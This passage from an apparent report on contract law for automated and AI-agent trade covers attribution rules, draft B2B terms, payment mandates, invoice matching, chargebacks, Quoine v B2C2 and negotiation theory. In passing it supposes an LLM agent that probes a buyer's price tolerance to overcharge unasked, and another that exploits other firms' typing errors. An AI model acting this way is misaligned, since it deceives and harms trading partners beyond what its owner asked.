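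Article 7 sets out who is responsible for an automated act. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out such acts. The guide lists factors that can identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the chain rents an agent and sets it to buy paint for its shops, the orders are attributed to the chain, no matter who owns the servers or whether the chain knew about a particular order.

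Under the article, an unexpected outcome is also not enough on its own to deny attribution, so the chain can't disown an order simply because nobody expected it. But the guide separates attribution from liability, so contract law, including the rules on mistake, still determines what the chain owes.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a limited escape. The supplier can't rely on the agent's act if two conditions hold:

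- The chain could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce strange results. It doesn't cover a person's typing mistakes. The parties can agree on a different rule, and the guide mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous trades.

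The second condition limits the escape to errors the other side could have noticed. If the chain normally buys 40 cases of paint and its agent orders 4,000, the supplier should probably have suspected an error. If the agent orders 60, the supplier has no reason to suspect one, and the chain has to take the paint. Article 8 therefore does little about small, plausible errors, which could be much more common than absurd ones.

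It is also unclear what a supplier "knew" when a program handled its side of the trade. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining a company's state of mind in such cases but left the matter to judges, who had already faced it in Singapore in *Quoine v B2C2*. The "should have known" part of article 8 makes this easier, because a court can consider what a reasonable supplier would have noticed and does not have to decide what the software "knew".

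### The American rules on electronic agents

The United States settled the basic question by statute much earlier. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means that can act without a person's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this definition is broad enough to include both automated purchasing software and AI shopping agents.

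Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract. In Ohio's version (Trellis, *Automated transaction contracts terms*), they can do so even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool. The result is close to article 7 of the UNCITRAL text.

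Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return whatever arrived and not have benefited from it. For example, the section protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a way out of purchases that people's own agents make, but the Act's wording is narrower. When two companies' agents trade with each other, no individual is dealing with the other side's agent, so this protection doesn't apply.

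Another part of section 10, more useful to companies, applies when partners agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That partner can avoid the effect of an erroneous message if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. A trading partner agreement could therefore require both sides to confirm any order above a certain size, and a supplier that skipped the confirmation would risk losing the sale.

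The rule was written for transmission errors, though, and it less clearly covers an agent that chose the wrong quantity and sent it correctly. The parties' contract and the law of mistake govern whatever section 10 doesn't cover.

### The 2026 draft terms

The closest successor to the EDI agreements is a set of contract terms that the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts. Version 7 of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), published in May 2026, is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

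The reason for writing such an agreement is the same as in the 1990s. Legislation based on the UNCITRAL model will probably take years, but companies can sign a contract now. In *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering options that included adopting the UNCITRAL model and drawing up voluntary contract terms.

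The draft has four main terms. Each company must set up its system in line with the contract. Each must use an "eligible" system, which the contract can define by name, technical specification or function, or as anything suitable. Neither company may challenge a contract merely because no human supervised the system. The fourth term covers attribution.

The strictest of several possible penalties for using an ineligible system is that the company is bound by whatever the system did, must compensate its partner for any losses, and can't claim that the outcome was unexpected. This could matter a good deal for LLM agents, because their makers often replace the underlying model. If the contract lists a system by name and version, an update might immediately make it ineligible.

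Unlike the EDI agreements, the draft has no terms on receipts, time limits for processing, or mistakes by intermediaries. The drafters expect companies to insert it into a wider contract, which would have to cover those matters.

#### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

Suppose the hardware chain replaces its reordering program with an LLM agent. The chain's contract with the supplier lets agents order decorating materials worth up to £200,000 at a time. The chain has instructed the agent, in its settings, never to hold more than eight weeks' stock. A normal order is 40 cases of white paint at £45 each, or £1,800. One night the agent reads a rumour about a paint shortage and orders 4,000 cases, for £180,000. The supplier's system accepts immediately.

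The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and they give different answers:

- **An act outside the parameters or purposes in the contract.** The agent bought paint and stayed below £200,000, so the outcome was not unexpected. If the limit had been £5,000, it would have been. Everything depends on a number that someone chose when drafting the contract.
- **An act that the parties could not reasonably have expected in that instance.** An order 100 times the usual size probably qualifies. But the definition also takes account of the nature of the system, so the supplier could argue that LLM agents are known to do strange things. If a court accepted that argument, the definition would give the least protection where agents are least predictable.
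- **An act that deviates from the settings or objectives chosen by the user in accordance with the contract.** The order broke the eight-week limit, so it was unexpected. The supplier never saw that limit. If the chain had only told the agent never to run out of paint, the order would have followed its instructions and the chain would have had no escape.

None of these definitions directly includes article 8's condition that the supplier knew or should have known about the error. The reasonableness test comes closest, because it refers to what both parties could expect.

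#### Four attribution options

All four options start from the rule that a company bears the legal effects of what its system does. They differ in how the company can escape an unexpected outcome. The table shows the result under each option if the contract's definition does cover the paint order and the chain discovers it the next morning, and the result if the chain says nothing for three weeks.

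| Option | The chain objects the next morning | The chain says nothing for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A: unexpected outcomes never bind the user | The order doesn't bind the chain | The order still doesn't bind the chain |
| B: the user may object, and both parties review the act | The chain escapes only if the supplier agrees | The order binds the chain |
| C: the user gives prompt notice to refuse or accept | The chain can refuse the order or keep it | The draft doesn't state the result |
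| D: the user gives prompt notice to refuse, or loses the right | The order doesn't bind the chain | The order binds the chain |

Option B has its own test of reasonableness, so it doesn't need a separate definition. It mostly obliges the parties to talk, because the supplier can refuse. That may be enough for companies that want to keep trading with each other, but it gives the chain little protection against a supplier that would rather have £180,000.

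Option A is the riskiest for the supplier, which could deliver the paint and learn weeks later that there was never a contract. Option C lets the chain gain from a price rise without risking a loss. If paint becomes more expensive overnight, the chain can keep an order that it would otherwise have refused. Option D still allows some of this, since the chain can keep the order by staying silent, but the supplier knows whether it has a contract once the time for a prompt notice has passed.

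### Should the owner be able to escape?

One argument for an escape clause is that owners have limited control over their agents. The chain can test its agent thoroughly and still fail to predict how it will react to a rumour. Making the chain pay £180,000 for something it neither wanted nor could have foreseen seems harsh, especially if the supplier noticed the odd quantity and said nothing. A small company might reasonably refuse to use an agent if one unintended order could bankrupt it.

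The supplier can fairly answer that the chain chose the agent, configured it and decided what it could read, and that the supplier had no say in any of this. The chain also keeps the savings when the agent works well. If the chain can make the supplier bear the losses from the agent's mistakes, it has less reason to test the agent or set a spending limit.

The supplier's reliance on the order is an even bigger problem. Once the supplier accepts the order, its own systems may buy more paint from the manufacturer and book lorries. The draft terms bind only the companies that signed them, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note, so undoing the chain's order doesn't release the supplier from its order to the manufacturer. Someone who made no mistake may then have to pay for the loss.

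The supplier also can't easily check a claim that the order was unexpected, because the chain holds the agent's settings and logs. The chain will be more tempted to make that claim after prices fall. If an EDI program had placed the order, an expert could compare it with the program's written rules. An LLM agent's reasons are much harder to reconstruct, and almost any single decision could look unexpected afterwards.

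Much of this disagreement depends on who could have prevented the mistake more easily. If an order was 100 times the usual size, the chain could have blocked it with a spending limit in ordinary software outside the language model, and the supplier could have held it for a person to check. Only the chain had any chance of catching an order for 60 cases instead of 40. Article 8 divides the risk roughly this way, protecting the owner only against errors that the other side should have noticed.

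Option D would probably work better with the same condition added. The chain could then get out of the order for 4,000 cases if it objected promptly, but not the order for 60. The supplier would also have a direct reason to check for absurd quantities, whereas the draft's first three options give it only an indirect one. This argument rests on incentives, because the terms are too new to have produced evidence of how companies behave under them.

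### Mandates that a machine can check

Much of the uncertainty about an agent's authority arises because the other party cannot see the limits of that authority. A mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do for its owner, is meant to make those limits visible. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around mandates.

The version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025 had two main ways for a user to authorise a purchase. A user who was present signed a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. A user who would be away signed an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent could then buy anything that met them.

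The signature is a number computed from the text of the mandate and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing one digit of the price limit makes the check fail. The seller's software can then compare the order with the mandate's conditions. If the mandate were to buy white paint for up to £2,000 by Friday, the software would check the signature, date, product and total. Ordinary code can make these checks, and another agent can't get around the limit with a cleverly worded message.

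The order for 4,000 cases would fail because its £180,000 total is over the £2,000 limit. A mandate would also help with the legal tests. If the supplier accepted the order anyway, it would struggle to argue under article 8 that it couldn't have known the chain didn't expect the order. If a contract used the definition based on the user's settings, the supplier would at least have seen the most important settings.

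Few companies had this protection in early 2026. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) described AP2 as a research proposal at the time, with no widely adopted reference implementation. They also argue that current agent-payment protocols leave gaps in authorisation, and that a successful attack on an agent's reasoning can compromise its payments.

Even when every check works, a valid mandate shows only that an order was within the limits, not that the owner wanted it. The earlier brush order, for £4,320 instead of £360, would have passed under a mandate to buy brushes for up to £5,000. So would an order from an agent that a seller had tricked into choosing the most expensive brushes under the limit.

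The signature also proves only that someone used the key. It doesn't show that this person was allowed to spend the company's money, or that nobody had stolen the key. The American Bar Association's model agreement dealt with the same weakness in its electronic signatures by requiring each company to secure its system, and a company that didn't could be liable for unauthorised messages.

A spending limit can also fail when an agent uses it more than once. If the chain's agent uses the same £2,000 mandate to order £1,800 of goods from each of three suppliers, each order may look valid to its supplier, but the chain has spent £5,400. Preventing this requires a running total that all three suppliers, or the payment provider, can check before an order is accepted.

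## Records, mismatches and disputes

Most disagreements in automated trade are small, such as two cases missing from a delivery, a price that is slightly too high or a late shipping notice. An arbitrator would cost more than the goods, so companies try to settle these disagreements with a program or a message. These methods rely on comparing documents, so they are much less useful when the documents agree but one company says it never wanted the deal.

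### Three-way matching

In three-way matching, the buyer's program compares the order, the warehouse's record of the goods received, and the invoice. It pays only if all three agree within a tolerance the company set in advance.

Suppose the hardware chain orders 40 cases of white paint at £45 each, a total of £1,800. The warehouse counts 38 cases, and the supplier bills for 40 cases at £45.60 each, a total of £1,824. The chain allows a difference of up to 2% in price and none in quantity.

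| | Order | Goods received | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | £45.00 | | £45.60 | 1.3% too high, within tolerance |
| Cases | 40 | 38 | 40 | Two cases too many, outside tolerance |

The program can hold the whole payment, or pay £1,732.80 for the 38 cases and dispute the other £91.20. If it had compared only the invoice with the order, it would have found a 1.3% difference and paid for two cases that never arrived.

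The chain can report the shortage in a receiving advice (X12's 861) and claim the money in a credit/debit adjustment (812). The supplier then either sends a credit or produces a delivery note showing that someone at the warehouse signed for 40 cases. EDIFACT has a message for disputing an invoice, COMDIS. These messages carry a reason code, so the supplier's program can work out why the supplier received £91.20 less than it billed.

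Tolerances save money because a clerk's time costs more than the £24 price difference on this order. But a supplier that learns the limit can overcharge by almost that much on every invoice. On purchases of £1 million a year, an extra 1.9% on each invoice would cost the chain £19,000 without stopping any payments. An LLM agent that prepares a supplier's invoices might find the limit by trial and error, even if nobody asked it to. The chain could guard against this by keeping a running total of each supplier's price differences, since honest errors should include undercharges as well as overcharges.

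Matching would also have caught the earlier brush order, because the invoice is for £4,320 and the amount due in the chain's own system is £360, but only after the lorry had delivered the brushes. Matching would not have caught the agent that bought 4,000 cases of paint after reading a rumour, because the order, the delivery and the invoice would all have agreed on 4,000.

### Deductions from suppliers' payments

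Many large retailers also fine suppliers for faulty messages, labels and shipments, and deduct these fines, called chargebacks, from their payments. A compliance manual lists a penalty for each type of error, so a program can detect a missing shipping notice and deduct the fine without anyone discussing it.

*Execution quality* (Craig, DeHoratius and colleagues, 2015) uses data from a major retailer's distribution centre to study supplier errors. Most involved documentation, bar codes and retail tickets, rather than the wrong quantities and late deliveries that earlier research had concentrated on. The retailer could correct such labelling and paperwork errors itself, for instance by relabelling boxes. In an earlier study by the same researchers, errors affected 7% of a retail chain's purchase orders, and the chain could correct 56% of the errors itself (Chicago Booth Review, *How Stores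 Can Minimize Supply-Chain Blunders*, 2016). Some errors became more common as orders got larger and others less common, so the buyer can reduce errors by changing the size of its orders.

There is a good case for automatic fines. A box with the wrong bar code holds up an automated warehouse, someone has to relabel it, and the goods reach the shops late. The supplier bears none of these costs unless the retailer charges for them. A published fine also costs little to collect and gives the supplier a reason to fix the problem.

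The argument depends on the size of the fine, though. If relabelling costs the retailer £20 and the fine is £200, the supplier has a reason to spend up to £200 preventing £20 of damage. If the fine is £2, the supplier has little reason to stop sending bad labels. Chicago Booth Review describes research finding that fines often don't match the cost of correcting errors.

Craig, DeHoratius and Klabjan (2020) collected compliance manuals from 111 retailers for *Execution Quality and Chargeback Penalties in Retail Supply Chains*. Most of the listed penalties concerned matters other than price, quantity, quality and delivery time. They then used game theory to model how retailers and suppliers would respond to the most common kinds of penalty, and concluded that these penalties coordinate the two sides poorly, which contradicts the advice in the trade press. The result comes from a model of incentives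 based on real manuals, so it doesn't measure how much money the penalties waste.

Suppliers complain mainly about the retailer's power, since it writes the manual, decides whether the supplier broke its rules, and already holds the money. Weber Logistics' *How Retail Chargebacks Work and What You Can Do About Them* warns that retailers don't always issue chargebacks correctly and advises suppliers to keep time-stamped EDI records to challenge them. But if a challenge costs £150 in staff time, a supplier will probably accept a mistaken £100 chargeback. SPS Commerce's *How The Best Operators Catch Preventable Chargebacks Early* says deductions can also affect the retailer's scorecard for a supplier, and therefore the supplier's future business.

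Weber and SPS Commerce both sell services to suppliers, and neither reports how often fines are wrongful. The complaint is still plausible, because a retailer that earns money from errors has little reason to make its manual clearer.

Detecting mismatches automatically seems easier to defend than collecting fines automatically. A retailer could send the evidence with each proposed fine, tie the amount to the measured cost, and wait a few weeks for objections before taking the money. LLM agents could make that waiting period more useful, because an agent could contest a £100 fine for pennies, but they would also make it much cheaper for a retailer to invent dubious claims.

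### Card payments by agents

If the chain's agent buys a few tins from an unfamiliar shop, it may pay by card, which allows outsiders to settle a dispute. The cardholder asks the bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback), and the merchant sends evidence to defend the charge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the cardholder's bank generally refunds an unauthorised payment first and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant has enough evidence of authorisation. The law firm saw no reliable, accepted way to provide that evidence when an agent had started the payment.

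US consumer law makes it fairly hard to call an agent's purchase unauthorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears that loss.

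Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the rules make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions as if they had initiated the purchase themselves. The rules also require defined payment instructions and require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. Neither Visa nor Mastercard had published a dispute code specifically for agent purchases.

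TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* describes an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 with travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The card is valid, the agent stays under the limit and the merchant processes the booking correctly. The dispute file has no place to record what the user asked for or how the agent interpreted it. TinyFish reports that cardholders who deny such a purchase still use the existing category for payments made without the card present.

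Existing payment categories don't fit agents' purchases well either. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out that card networks divide transactions into those where the cardholder takes part at the time and those that a merchant carries out later with the cardholder's earlier authorization. A purchase that an agent makes while its owner sleeps doesn't clearly belong to either category.

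American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases made through registered AI agents, according to TechRound. This avoids much of the argument about blame and could work well for a flight or a pair of shoes, but a card company seems unlikely to offer the same cover for £180,000 of paint.

Reversing one payment also doesn't undo the trades that depend on it. In *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, Visa acknowledges that there is no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents in a chain.

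### Arbitration, courts and the records they need

Companies that trade on account usually have no card network to settle their disputes. Article 12 of the European Commission's model EDI agreement lets them choose between arbitration by one or three people and a court they name in advance. Both are too slow and expensive for anything but large sums, and both depend on good records.

Article 8 requires each company to keep its own complete, chronological and unaltered record of the messages for at least three years after a transaction ends, or longer if national law requires it. Each company must store messages as it sent or received them. It must also be able to print them in human-readable form, and must keep any equipment needed to do so. These duties continue even if the partners end the agreement.

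The rule about the original format would matter in the brush dispute. The supplier's database lists 120 cases and the chain's lists 120 pieces, and each company could blame the other's translation software. The original message has the code CA (case) in the unit field. If both logs contain that code, the error happened before the chain sent the order.

Under article 4, the partners agree that courts may admit these records and that the contents count as true unless someone produces contrary evidence. This applies only to records kept as the agreement requires, so a company that edited its log after a dispute began would lose that advantage.

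When each company keeps its own log, tampering is risky because the other company has a copy. But if the logs differ, a judge still has to decide which one to believe. A signed receipt settles that more directly. The supplier's software computes a hash of the order, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and includes it in the receipt before signing. Two years later, the chain can produce the order and the receipt, and anyone can check that the order matches the hash.

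This provides non-repudiation of receipt, meaning that the supplier can't credibly deny having received that exact order. The chain's signature on the order provides non-repudiation of origin. The European agreement's security measures include both, but only the checks on a message's sender and integrity are mandatory. An ordinary X12 syntax receipt has no hash of the order, so on its own it is weaker evidence of what the order contained.

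The records establish what was sent, and sometimes that is enough, since the chain is normally responsible for its own software's mistakes. They don't prove that the chain wanted 1,440 brushes, or that the person or program using its key had permission to order them. To find out what the chain intended, a court needs other evidence. If an LLM agent placed the order, the court would need at least the agent's instructions, the model version and everything the agent had read beforehand.

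The agent's owner holds all of that and could edit it after a bad trade. One remedy would be to send the other company a hash of the agent's log with every order. The log would stay private, but the hash would expose any later change. The other company would still have to trust that the log was complete when it was hashed.

### An absurd price and a clear record

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades in which nobody disputed the messages and the trading programs worked as written. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there with a program that calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. The program's main designer, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use if there were too few orders to calculate from.

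In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its own pricing program. That program had placed nearly all the orders that kept the market active, and over six days the remaining orders ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was eventually B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate.

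B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine warned in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the contract did not give it that right. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the two customers had bought by mistake.

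In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party knew about the mistake. In some cases it is enough that the other party behaved unconscionably and should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2, and hadn't thought in detail about how such a trade might occur. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work,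 not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

Quoine had instead proposed imagining the traders meeting in person just before the deal. The majority called this test artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review, he asked what would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

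The majority's approach relied on the program being deterministic, so that the same input always gave the same output. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so it made sense to ask why. With an LLM agent, there may be nobody to ask. Suppose a buyer's agent mistakenly offers £4,500 a case for paint instead of £45, and the supplier's agent accepts. The supplier's sales manager had only told the agent to get good prices, another company had trained the model, and nobody at either company had considered a price of £4,500.

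The supplier's agent might even have written in its log that the buyer seemed to have added two zeros. If only people's knowledge counts, the supplier did not know about the mistake and keeps the money. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had similarly worried that the trial judgment could let companies escape the law of mistake entirely by trading through programs. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. That works for a fallback price that someone typed in, but it helps much less when the owner gave the agent a goal and let it set the prices.

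The majority's test does apply to a manager who reads the logs, sees the agent exploiting other companies' typing errors, and lets it continue. It therefore gives managers a reason not to read the logs. A reasonable-person test avoids this problem because a court can examine the price, and it resembles the "should have known" condition in the UNCITRAL model law. The drawback is uncertainty. Almost everyone would recognise a price 250 times too high as a mistake, but many companies that regret paying 20% too much would also go to court.

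Companies can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on a price range and a period, say an hour, in which either side can cancel a trade priced outside that range. Quoine had a similar provision on its website but failed to make it part of the contract.

### Tying an acceptance to one version of an offer

A log of two chatty agents can be accurate and still leave it unclear what they agreed. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, designed a record system to fix this. It has six requirements:

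- The recipient of a record can verify whose key signed it.
- Signatures link every request, proposal and decision to its author in a record that the authorised parties can keep.
- Published formats let a participant who joins halfway through read the record.
- A reply identifies the exact version of what it answers.
- Participants can find each other and retrieve the earlier records they are allowed to see.
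- The system controls who can read a record and what private information an agent may send out.

They tested these requirements against the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol supported the first five but couldn't restrict access to individual records, which is unsurprising for a system built for public posts.

The fourth requirement matters most for disputes. In Eberhardt and Habiba's example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. One hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams each, the airline proposes 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. Suppose the airline's compliance agent approved the first offer, and the final one has a lower price but harsher cancellation charges. An "approved, go ahead" message could refer to either offer. In their design, the approval and the acceptance each contain a hash of one specific offer,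 so an approval of the 640 version can't authorise the 600 version.

In this design, the airline's software also reserves the most the deal could cost, 72,000 dirhams, before the airline accepts. It refuses any deal that would push the airline's total commitments and reservations over budget. With a budget of 200,000, the airline can add a second hotel for 58,000 and a third for 52,000. This would stop an agent from spending the same mandate three times, as long as every purchase goes through the same ledger.

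The hotel then either confirms and allocates the rooms, or permanently closes the offer. If the airline hears nothing by the deadline, it keeps the money reserved, because the hotel's confirmation may still be on its way. The European EDI agreement instead lets a sender that gets no receipt cancel after notifying the receiver. Eberhardt and Habiba's rule is safer for the hotel, but the airline's money could stay reserved indefinitely if the hotel's system never recovers.

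The researchers tested these rules in a small computer model of two deals, covering up to 576 possible states, and found no violations. When they removed the budget check, the airline could overspend, and when they released the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. But the rooms and prices are invented, and the software that would check authority and reserve money exists only as a specification. The study also doesn't test whether the system resists prompt injection.

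It also doesn't measure whether a shared record works better than ordinary signed messages between two companies. Eberhardt and Habiba's analysis of the full case, with three competing hotels, suggests that it often won't. No hotel may see the others' offers, so each can read only its own exchange with the airline, which its own log would already contain. Only the airline can connect all three deals. A shared record might still help the airline's auditors, who later have to work out why one hotel got 120 rooms and another got 80, but Eberhardt and Habiba have so far only described the experiment that would test this.

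## Negotiation protocols and what they can guarantee

An EDI purchase order usually applies terms that people have already negotiated, such as the hardware chain's price of £45 for a case of white paint. If LLM agents also do the bargaining, they need rules for reaching a deal, and their owners need to know how much protection those rules give.

Research on bargaining between machines, which goes back to around 1980, separates the negotiation protocol from each party's strategy. The protocol sets out who may propose what and when, and what ends the negotiation. A strategy is how one party chooses among the allowed moves. For example, "each supplier may send one price before noon on Friday" is a protocol rule, and "open at £49 and don't go below £42" is a strategy. A trading platform can enforce a protocol because it receives every move, but it has no access to the parties' strategies.

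In most of the examples below, the supplier loses money if it sells for less than £40 a case, and the paint is worth £50 a case to the chain. Any price in between benefits both, so they are bargaining over how to split the £10 difference.

### Announce, bid, award

Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol in 1980 as a way for computers to share out work. One computer announces a task, others that could do it send bids, and the first computer awards the task to the bidder it prefers. The winner can then announce parts of the task and collect bids for those. The hardware chain could announce that it wants 400 cases of paint by 9 November, collect bids until noon on Friday and award the order. The suppliers still have to decide how much to bid, and the chain has to decide whether a fast delivery is worth a higher price.

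*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a message system built on this pattern for personal LLM agents. Every message has a declared type (a call for proposals, an offer, an acceptance, a rejection or an acknowledgement), and a gateway checks its format before delivering it. The buyer can close a round at the first valid offer or wait for all the offers.

Language models have not yet negotiated through LLM-X. Its tests used scripted Python programs instead and measured delays and message counts. The system ran for 12 hours with 12 bidding programs and carried 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds. The logs from the two-minute tests of the wait-for-all rule contain no acceptances or rejections. The tests are decent evidence that the system can carry typed offers reliably, which EDI networks have done for decades, but they don't show what deals would result.

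### One-way concessions

In Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's monotonic concession protocol, two parties each propose a deal at the same time in every round. If either party likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise, in the next round, each must repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the other side, so neither can take back a concession. If neither side concedes, the talks fail.

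Suppose the chain proposes £42 and the supplier £49. If the smallest step is a penny, at least one side has to concede at least a penny in every round, so the protocol guarantees that the talks end within about 700 more rounds. It doesn't guarantee a deal, and the price depends on the two sides' strategies. If the chain raises its offer by £1 a round while the supplier comes down by a penny, the chain will pay about £49.

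Rosenschein and Zlotkin also studied a strategy that leads to a more even split, based on the work of the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each party divides what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal by what it would gain from its own. This gives £7 divided by £8, or 0.88, for the chain and £7 divided by £9, or 0.78, for the supplier. The supplier's lower number means it has more to lose if the talks fail, so it concedes just enough to make the chain's number the lower one, for instance by moving to £47.50. The numbers are then 0.69 for the chain and 0.73 for the supplier, so the chain concedes next. If both continue this way, they end up at about £45.

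To do this arithmetic, each side has to know the other's limit. If the supplier convincingly pretends that its cost is £44, the same steps lead to about £47.

### Taking turns

Under the alternating offers protocol, one party makes an offer and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 what two perfectly rational parties would do if delay made a deal worth less to them. Each has a discount factor, and a factor of 0.9 means that £1 agreed in the next round is worth 90p now.

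Call the discount factors d1 for the party that proposes first and d2 for the other. Let x be the first proposer's share, and y the share that the other party would get if it were the one proposing. The first proposer has to offer exactly what the other could get by refusing and proposing in the next round, so 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives:

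x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If both factors are 0.9, x is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 0.526. The chain, proposing first, offers £44.74 and keeps £5.26 of the £10. The supplier accepts immediately, because the £5.26 it could get in the next round is worth only £4.74 now. If the supplier's factor were 0.4, the chain would keep about 94% of the £10.

Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so their per-round discount factors should be very close to 1. If both are 0.999, the first proposer gets 50.03%, so going first hardly matters. But relative patience still matters. If the factors are 0.999 and 0.998, the more patient party gets about two thirds.

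The result depends on strong assumptions. Both parties must know how much there is to split and how patient the other is. They must be able to keep making offers forever and have no other partner to turn to. Each must calculate perfectly and know that the other does too. Without that shared knowledge, they may not agree immediately, because a party may refuse a good offer to look patient.

LLM agents follow the theory loosely. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Both knew the discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

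In the main test, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. Patience mattered more than who went first, though less than the theory predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, a version of the theory adapted to private information predicted that the buyer would get about 13%, but LLM buyers got 40%. With the factors reversed, the theory predicted 91% and LLM buyers got 71%. The agents took about three rounds on average, while the theory predicted one or two.

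Patience here was only a number in the prompt, so a company in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. But both agents saw the same number, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would believe an opponent that claimed to be patient.

### Worthwhile trades that fall through

No protocol can fully remove the problem illustrated by the supplier that pretends its cost is £44. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. Suppose only the supplier knows its cost and only the chain knows what the paint is worth to it. Suppose also that the possible costs and values overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade makes sense. Then no procedure that both sides join voluntarily, and that runs without outside money, will complete every worthwhile trade.

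Suppose the supplier's cost for a case of paint and its value to the chain could each be anything from £40 to £50, with every amount equally likely. Each side submits a sealed price. If the chain's price is at least as high as the supplier's, they trade at the midpoint. The supplier's real cost is £44 and the paint is worth £46 to the chain, so a trade would create £2 of value per case.

The supplier can often get a better price by asking for slightly more than £44, and the chain can do so by bidding slightly less than £46. In the standard solution, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the supplier asks for £45.17 and the chain bids £44.83, so they don't trade. With these strategies, they trade only if the chain's value exceeds the supplier's cost by at least £2.50, and on average about 16% of the possible gains are lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no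 other voluntary, unsubsidised protocol loses less on average in this case.

Anyone who promises an agent protocol that always finds the deal should therefore explain which condition the protocol gives up. A platform could subsidise trades, or companies could let an auditor check their costs. More intelligent agents wouldn't help, because an intelligent agent acting for its owner will also shade its price. A neutral program that both sides trusted with their price limits wouldn't help either, because either owner could give it a false limit.

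The theorem doesn't apply everywhere. If the supplier's cost is certainly below £44 and the paint is certainly worth more than £46, a fixed price of £45 always works. The losses also tend to shrink quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

In Liang and Xu's main test, the seller's cost was public and a profitable trade always existed, so the agents never faced the uncertainty that causes the losses. That they reached a deal 98.9% of the time is therefore not a counterexample.

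### Equal rules and unequal results

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has compared strategies under common rules since 2010. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 contest, which attracted 42 teams. In its supply-chain league, each program runs a simulated factory, negotiates with several suppliers or customers at once, and pays a penalty if it doesn't meet its contracts. In the harder track, it also has to agree on delivery dates and pay for storage.

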